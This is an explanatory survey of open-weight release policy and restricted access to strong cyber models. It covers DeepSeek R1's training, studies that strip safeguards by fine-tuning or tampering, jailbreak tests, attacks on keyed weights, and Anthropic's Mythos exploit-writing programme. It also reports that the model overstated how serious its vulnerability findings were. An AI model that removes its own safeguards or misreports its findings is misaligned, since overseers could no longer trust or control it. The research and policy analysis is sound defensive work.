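In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that the risks of releasing some highly capable models' weights could outweigh the benefits. They worried about disinformation, targeted email scams and attacks on critical infrastructure. They also looked for other ways to achieve the aims of open source, since a developer might be able to support outside research without giving everyone the weights.

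Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete analysis could still be right, but was not enough on its own to show that open-weight models increased the risk.

The two groups were partly discussing different models. Kapoor and colleagues assessed models that people could already download, about which it was at least possible to collect evidence. The most direct evidence of misuse of a stronger, unreleased model comes only after its release, when the developer can no longer take back the weights. Waiting for proof of harm therefore risks getting it too late, but restricting every model on suspicion may sacrifice research and competition without preventing any harm. Testing a model before release can reduce the uncertainty, and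 developers have since run such tests on newer open-weight models.

The US government faced the same choice in 2024. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department for a report on open-weight models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) in response. NTIA considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring, which meant that the government should not restrict the weights "at this time" but should collect evidence and keep the ability to respond quickly to specific risks.

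NTIA did not find that open weights were safe. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that measuring marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult even if it could predict perfectly how well models would perform. NTIA also admitted that it had little insight into future models. Its advice on restrictions applied to the systems available in July 2024, and much stronger open-weight models have been released since. A government that monitors open models can still restrict later ones, but it cannot recall those released in the meantime.

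## Published training methods and tests of what open weights add (2025–2026)

By 2024 the developers of the strongest models were publishing little about how they made them. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model about as good at mathematics as OpenAI's o1, along with a long paper on how it was trained. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* that September.

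### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how they started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely.

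DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A simple program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against a set of tests, so nobody had to grade the reasoning. The training program then subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards varied. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, within limits on how far the model can change at once. DeepSeek's method doesn't need the second model, often as large as the first, that the usual method uses to predict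 how well each answer will do.

R1-Zero's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most produced by the partly trained model, and applied reinforcement learning again.

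The paper also includes practical know-how that developers usually keep private. It lists the learning rates and the number of practice problems of each kind, including 26,000 in mathematics. When the team used another model as the grader, R1's rewards could keep rising while its programming got worse, so the team used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues also describe two approaches that they gave up. They tried rewarding each step of the working, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct. They also tried searching through possible continuations, as game-playing programs do, but text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves.

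The *Nature* version disclosed for the first time that this training took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That figure excludes early trials on a smaller model. It also excludes the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

### How public the know-how became

Researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, the published method left out something important. DeepSeek told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI, though it acknowledged that the web text used to train the base model included answers written by other AI systems. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, told Scientific American that he could not completely rule out the use of OpenAI's outputs,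 but that other laboratories' replication attempts suggested the method was good enough without them.

Those attempts support the central finding that a model can learn to reason well if training simply rewards correct answers, but they don't show that anyone could have rebuilt R1 itself. DeepSeek did not publish its pre-training data. The paper promises the data for the later stages, but has only "xxx" where the web address should be. It only outlines the training software, as four modules that pass work to each other, and the code it lists is for running the model, not training it. Subbarao Kambhampati, another reviewer, was still impressed, saying in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand".

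A few developers have published more. *Apertus 1.5*, from October 2026, comes with its training code and identifies which version of each dataset the developers used. The K2 Team's documentation of its six models is similarly complete. Outsiders can therefore now get nearly all the know-how for some capable models, although not for the strongest ones.

Even a full description of DeepSeek's method is of limited use without a strong base model. Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. A rival therefore has to spend millions of dollars pre-training a base model or use one whose weights are already public. Many researchers applied the method to existing open-weight models.

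Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to measuring what a finished model adds to a published method. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. They then fine-tuned the same starting model on the 800,000 examples prepared with their larger models, a technique called distillation, and that version scored 72.6%. At this size, access to a stronger model's outputs helped much more than knowing how to do the training, and distillation took far less computing. A service can limit how many such outputs a rival collects, but anyone with R1's weights can generate as many as their computers allow.

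### What researchers learned from weights

Weights are also useful to people who don't want to build a rival model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models make it hard to draw reliable scientific conclusions, and that the extra information companies supply generally doesn't solve the problem. With the weights, a researcher can see the probability the model gives to every possible next token. The researcher's own copy also stays the same even if the company changes or retires the model behind its service.

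Some safety research has to alter the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared ordinary testing, in which people send questions and read the answers, with tests that change the model's weights or internal activity. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behavior, because a better question might draw out something worse. Tampering gives a closer estimate of how much an attacker could extract. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared models that had safeguards with copies that had lost them, and found that the difference in dangerous capabilities grew with model size.

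Researchers could not have obtained either result through a service that only answers questions. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and researchers once removed a closed model's protections that way. But the company can inspect the training examples, refuse them or close the account, and it does not normally let customers edit the model's internals. However, both studies are partly about a danger that releasing weights creates, so they are a strong reason to let researchers test a model before its release but a weaker reason to release it.

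Auditors can also examine a model's weights without a public release, by working under contract on the developer's own computers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send queries cannot examine a model thoroughly. Tse and colleagues conclude that anyone auditing an open-weight model needs its weights and internal states, because attackers will have them, and they recommend giving auditors full access before release.

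This depends on the developer's agreement, and outsiders cannot always get even ordinary access. Guo and colleagues found it difficult to use o1 from mainland China, so they compared R1 with OpenAI's published scores. R1 had no such access restriction, and users had downloaded it 10.9 million times by September 2025. Hardware did limit who could run the full model, since DeepSeek's instructions are written for 16 specialised chips. DeepSeek also published six smaller models distilled from R1, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters.

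### What an attacker gains

On its own service, DeepSeek runs R1 behind a "risk control system" that can block dangerous exchanges, but people who download the weights get the model without it. The company tested R1 with and without the system, using harmful questions combined with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get round a model's safeguards. R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the system. With it, the figure fell to 4.3%, mostly because the system refused to answer. Another AI model counted an answer as unsafe if it judged that the answer broke safety guidelines, so the test didn't measure how many answers would have helped anyone do serious harm.

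Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model by training it further. The model's two versions, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). The company had delayed the release that summer, citing safety. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the tests. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other developers.

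In both fields the altered model remained weaker than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its threshold for high risk. But on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model, according to Zhang. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models but would not advance them much, and it released the model.

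This was the kind of marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues had called for, and it was better than relying on the original model's safeguards. But a score on set tasks doesn't show whether someone could carry out a real attack. The result also depended on how well OpenAI's staff played the attacker, and other people can keep trying with better methods for as long as copies of the weights exist. Part of the reassurance came from the fact that other companies had already released comparable models. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) welcomed the testing in *Beyond the Binary* as a possible precedent, but pointed out that it was voluntary and had no external oversight.

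### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can strip out safeguards, a developer might instead try to release a model that never learned the dangerous material. Post-training methods for making a model forget such material have worked poorly. Tse and colleagues report that these "unlearning" methods tend to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and that researchers have undone the best of them by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

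In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered pre-training text to remove documents that could help someone create a biological threat, then used it to train several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models trained on the filtered text resisted this far longer than models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated tasks.

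Filtering works because fine-tuning has to teach missing knowledge almost from nothing, whereas it can quickly restore a skill that training has suppressed. An attacker with enough text and computing power can still teach the model what was filtered out. It is simpler to supply the dangerous information in the prompt or through a search tool, and O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could use it. Filtering protects best against people who would not know what to look up.

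Filtering also depends on knowing which documents produce which abilities. Researchers have not worked this out in general, and it looks especially difficult in cybersecurity. A developer can remove specialised texts on pathogens and still have a useful general model, but the programming skill that helps people find flaws in software also helps them write software. Zhang makes the same point about much of what models know of biology and chemistry. Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate researchers use, so they would need a different model.

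### One set of weights with a key

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) designed Tiered Language Models, whose weights anyone can download but which have some abilities that appear only when the user has a secret key. Earlier researchers had trained models to respond to a password in the prompt, but attackers could recover the locked abilities by fine-tuning on a small number of examples. The new key is instead a list of small model components to swap between layers, involving about 5% of the weights. Users without the key run the weights in their published order and get the public model.

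Rearranging an ordinary model's weights would ruin it, so El Feghali and colleagues trained theirs to work in both arrangements. During pre-training, they updated the movable weights only in the keyed arrangement, so the public model had to rely on the other 95%. They then trained the model on its private material by adjusting only the movable weights and penalizing any change in the public model's behavior. Training the extra arrangement can add as little as about 5% to the computation used in pre-training.

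The experiments used models with 180 million and 650 million parameters, and trained them on harmless skills in place of dangerous ones. The larger model learned Spanish with the key, while the public version's Spanish did not improve. After training on the Alpaca examples, the keyed version won more than 85% of comparisons on a test of following instructions, and the public version won about 15%. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies, which it recalled perfectly with the key and not at all without it.

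El Feghali and colleagues then attacked the smaller model. They fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies, but this recovered none of the other half. When they tried incomplete keys, recall stayed near zero until they had more than 90% of the key. A statistical trace made some of the movable weights detectable, but finding them does not reveal how to rearrange them.

These are good results for an early experiment, but even the larger model has less than 1% as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss. El Feghali and colleagues offer no mathematical proof of security and expect that a determined attacker could try methods they did not. In their first attack, the public model memorised the biographies it was given about as fast as a model that had never had a lock. An attacker with suitable training material can therefore teach the public version a dangerous skill without the key.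 *Deep Ignorance* tested resistance to this kind of training, so a developer would probably need to filter the public training text as well.

The key is small enough to copy easily. It takes up about 13 kilobytes for the 650-million-parameter model, and El Feghali and colleagues estimate 266 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion parameters, which is smaller than most photographs. They present the small size as an advantage because authorised users can receive a key almost instantly. But if one of those users posted the key online, anyone could get it just as quickly and use it to unlock any copy of the weights already downloaded.

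### Downloads for credentialed researchers

Other proposals would give selected people the whole model. Özcan and colleagues suggested in July 2025 that developers could let only credentialed researchers download models that exceed a danger threshold but have clear scientific value. Their examples were dbGaP, an American database of genetic studies, and UK Biobank, which holds health records from volunteers. Both check who applicants are and require them to keep the data secure.

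Two proposals in 2026 included controlled downloads. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.AI, listed controlled downloads for approved users among the options for models of intermediate risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would let regulators or an independent body sort models into three tiers. Models for learning would have open weights. People might have to register and prove their identity before downloading more capable models for research and development. The most capable models would not be downloadable, and vetted organisations would use them through a service.

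The comparison with medical data is only partly encouraging. Institutions there have shown they can vet thousands of researchers and hold them to security rules, and scientists who leak data risk their careers. But few people outside research have a use for genetic records, while anyone with the right hardware can use a leaked model, as the spread of LLaMA showed.

After a leak, most of the remaining controls fail quickly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200. Only one skilled person has to do this, because everyone else can download the altered version. Licence restrictions on a model's use also often disappear when people upload modified copies, according to a 2026 study cited by Tse and colleagues. Developers could put a hidden mark in each researcher's copy to identify the source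 of a leak. The marks might make researchers more careful, but people can remove them with some effort.

Özcan and colleagues also proposed secure environments where researchers can experiment on a model without receiving its weights, much as Shevlane had suggested. Such environments would suit audits and much interpretability work if the developer let researchers alter the model inside them, but they would cost more to run than a download page.

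How long access restrictions have to hold matters as much as how strong they are. When Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through a service, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. If it had sent those partners the weights instead, a leak would only have made the weights public earlier than planned. If a developer never intends to publish a model, every researcher with a copy would have to keep it secure for as long as the model remained dangerous.

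## Claude Mythos Preview and access for defenders first (April–November 2026)

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. About 50 organisations could use the model as a service, through Project Glasswing, to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic did not send the weights to outside researchers.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

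Early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company spent 24 hours checking how the model behaved before letting staff use it widely from 24 February. In later tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote exploits for them without human help. Anthropic restricted the model because the same skills would help attackers, although its safety policy did not require it to do so.

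Carlini and colleagues ran simple tests in which they put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model in about a paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. If it found a flaw, it wrote a report with an exploit. The researchers assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

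In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The search took a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was the larger worry. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. A public release would therefore have helped many people who could use an exploit but not write one, the group Shevlane and Dafoe had warned about in 2020.

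The model's skill at attacking software came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this, so other developers could expect their own models to gain the same skill as they improved.

Carlini and colleagues based their long-term hope on the history of fuzzers, which are automated tools for finding software flaws. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now run them routinely on important open-source software. Language models could give defenders a similar advantage by finding flaws in new code before it is released. In the meantime, the danger comes from older code already in use. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer only finds flaws, while Mythos Preview could also write the exploit, which saves an attacker much more work.

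### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic started with 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms limited their use of the model to cybersecurity. They could search their own and open-source software for flaws, and test their defences by staging attacks on their own systems.

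Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received. It also gave $4 million, equal to 4% of the maximum for free use, to open-source security groups to help open-source maintainers handle the extra work from the model's findings.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called the programme "really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. He thought defenders had about six months before open-weight models became as good at finding flaws.

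On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, or maintained software that other organisations relied on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

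### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much shorter list.

OpenAI wanted to grant access by checking people's identity against clear criteria, and to automate more of those checks over time. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But at first it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse fewer security requests, only to a limited number of vetted companies, organisations and researchers.

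By May the programme had several levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with one published software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only to a few approved users, would also attack a live website. OpenAI said this version was meant to be more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5, but not much more capable.

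The companies differed partly because OpenAI was mostly loosening restrictions on models that the public could already use, while Anthropic was offering a model that nobody outside the programme could use. An impostor who got through OpenAI's checks therefore gained less.

### How large an advance it was

The best outside evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tested the model in simulated attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

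The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, a task it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But no one was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

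Tests of exploit-writing showed a larger gap. ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 program with 21 of them. No other model did this with the same tools, and the only other model on the public scoreboard to do it succeeded with two flaws, using private software. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, but the Carnegie Mellon team checked the results. Mythos Preview also carried out a method of attack that one of that team, Seunghyun Lee, had earlier discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

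The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 such tests into a single index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one the partners received, and found little difference between it and GPT-5.5.

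Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, since most of the tests measured exploit-writing. By its count, 21 large organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million in free use, so they were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than discovering it.

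Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also suggest a smaller gain. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one new vulnerability, of low severity. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, though later evidence weakened the claim about judgement.

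Anthropic's reason for withholding the model depended more on the model's ability to write exploits, for which the evidence was strong, than on its ability to find flaws. The case for giving defenders access did depend on finding flaws, and there it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the effect of the money spent searching.

### What defenders had fixed by 22 May

After one month, most partners had each found hundreds of flaws rated high or critical, and together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which runs services for websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The Firefox figure is more useful because it counts repairs, whereas Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 its partners had fixed.

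Anthropic also used Mythos Preview itself to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws, but only 1,094 were serious.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Its public dashboard showed higher figures that day, with 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched (Coopersmith (2026), in the mailing-list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The dashboard counted flaws of every severity and included 1,129 reports that Anthropic had sent without a human check at maintainers' request.

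The low number of repairs had several causes. Maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and most of that time remained. Some also fix flaws without announcing the fixes, so Anthropic probably undercounted them. But many maintainers were overloaded, and a few asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

Companies could move faster on their own code. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used Opus 4.7, a model already available to the public, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These may have been easier than the ones Mythos Preview found. Still, the result suggests that open-source projects were short of people to check and repair flaws, and that a better model for finding flaws did not solve that shortage.

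### Reading Anthropic's public ledger

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in June that there was "something fishy" about the figures, since almost none of the flaws had been patched. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. He also said it was untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

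Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, because a description of an unpatched flaw helps attackers. To let people check its claims later, it published a hash of each finding. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it changes if even one word of the document changes. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company has not rewritten the report. A matching hash shows that Anthropic had the finding by the time it posted the hash, but not whether the flaw is serious, so Schneier's complaint remained fair for the undisclosed flaws. His claim about finding flaws went further than the evidence, though Epoch AI had also found that evidence inconclusive.

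The hashes are in a public ledger of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The security company VulnCheck has repeatedly compared the ledger with the dashboard. In June VulnCheck found that the ledger still showed 27 fixed flaws and had not been updated since its launch nearly three weeks earlier. The counts have since grown as follows.

| Update | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger |
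|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 27 |
| Late August | 26,153 | 2,298 (from the ledger) | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The August figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity (2026). The later counts include flaws found by other Claude models, so they do not measure Mythos Preview alone.

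In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic had found 37,966 flaws and that only 217 were fixed, 15 more than in September. That comparison makes the programme look worse than it was, because the 37,966 includes every possible flaw, counted before human review. Anthropic (2026) had reported only 5,087 to maintainers. By the dashboard's count, maintainers had patched 629 of those (about 12%), 208 more than in August.

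The ledger and the dashboard give nearly the same total for the flaws Anthropic had reported, but different numbers for how many of these had a patch. The ledger marks 4,866 as reported and 217 as fixed, a total of 5,083. Timing probably explains much of the gap, because Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, and the ledger may list a flaw as merely reported until then. Anthropic has not explained the difference, and someone who read only the ledger would think that repairs had almost stopped.

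VulnCheck also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings were real, since the ledger contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. The percentage comes from outside firms, which had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 as real. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include flaws someone had already reported and ones that maintainers do not intend to fix, so the percentage does not show how often a report was useful.

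It also does not cover the 3,225 reports that Anthropic had sent directly to maintainers without the firms' review, which made up almost two-thirds of the total. In October Anthropic had put the number of such reports at nearly 5,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic later discovered that many of its reports described the same flaws and stopped counting the duplicates, which it had already sent.

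Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. Curl is especially well tested, so a larger share of reports may be real in other projects. But unchecked reports leave maintainers, who were already short of time, to sort real flaws from false ones.

The model also tended to exaggerate how serious its findings were. Among the ledger's findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 cases. Maintainers know better how people use their software, though they may also have reasons to play down its faults.

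VulnCheck counted 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers were known to have used only two of them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that this count omits any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. The programme aimed to fix flaws before anyone used them, so the low number of attacks could mean either that it worked or that the flaws were unimportant.

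By November the published entries included flaws in the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. So defenders had made real use of the head start, but nearly seven months in, seven of every eight open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

### Who was left out, and who got in uninvited

The partners were mostly large American companies. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* pointed out that schools, hospitals and small utilities could not take part and often use old systems that no longer get patches. It predicted that many of these organisations would move to services run by the few companies with early access, which might make the organisations safer but would also give those companies more power. European governments asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national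 security. The US administration reportedly opposed a plan to admit another 70 organisations.

Anthropic could reply that repairing widely used software protects everyone who uses it, including people with no access to the model. A hospital benefits from the repairs to Firefox without searching the browser's code itself. But it has to install the update, and the repairs don't help with software written specially for the hospital. The June expansion partly answered the complaint from abroad. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so a list of 200 could only be a start.

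Despite the restricted list, at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview by early May, through one of Anthropic's vendors. SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026) noted that, as of 29 April, Anthropic had not named the vendor or explained how it happened. If the group only used the service, Anthropic could shut it out, which Meta could not do to the people who had copied LLaMA. But Anthropic could not undo anything the group had already learned, and a single working exploit can do a lot of damage. The incident also shows that vetting partners is not enough if outsiders can gain access through a vendor.

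Just Security made the more basic objection that restriction helps only temporarily, because other companies, including Chinese developers of open-weight models, would catch up. Anthropic agreed and had designed the programme around that expectation.

### Fable for the public, Mythos for vetted users

Anthropic had said from the start that it eventually wanted to offer models this capable to everyone. On 22 May it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to do so, and on 2 June that it had yet to develop them. A week later it announced Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards that block or limit its work in dangerous areas, alongside Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The public's protection would now depend on these new safeguards.

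Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that both companies had settled on selective access, which let them sell powerful models while deciding which defenders got the strongest tools. A security company's advantage, which for decades had come mainly from its staff, data and equipment, now also depended on an AI company's approval.

After a US export order interrupted access to both models in June, Anthropic widened the use of Mythos 5 again. In August it built the model into Claude Security, a product that searches a customer's code and suggests patches. This let customers use the model to find flaws without giving them unrestricted access to it. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, a qualified person still had to approve any change to the code.

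In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. The arrangement resembles the Tiered Language Models of El Feghali and colleagues, except that Anthropic keeps the weights. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The difference came from tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered, so the public loses very little for that kind of work. Mythos 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price in April.

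Safeguards had become more important than which model a developer restricted. Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can use, scored 67.6% on a test of complete cyberattacks after Anthropic removed its safeguards, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. A developer that restricts only its most powerful model can therefore overlook dangerous abilities in the models it releases to everyone.

### How researchers apply now

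On 6 October Anthropic replaced its earlier arrangements for security work with three levels of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). All three include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 and the newest Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards adjusted to each level.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
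| Red Team Access | Writing exploits and staging authorised attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most dangerous techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

An independent researcher or open-source maintainer can apply for Defense Access with a government identity document, a description of the work and, if asked, a live photograph. This is much easier than joining Project Glasswing was in April. An applicant's record also matters less than it did to Meta in 2022, when the company favoured people with earlier publications.

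Red Team Access requires evidence of competence. A testing firm can show, for example, that it was recently credited with finding a flaw or that it belongs to a recognised professional body. Organisations running their own tests must confirm that someone with authority over the system has approved each one. They also need background checks and secure, company-controlled devices. These rules reduce the risk of a break-in as well as of admitting the wrong people, which matters after the vendor incident.

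Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic moved the existing members of Project Glasswing to this level. A foreign researcher who wants the fewest restrictions therefore needs approval from a company and a government, both of which may have other interests.

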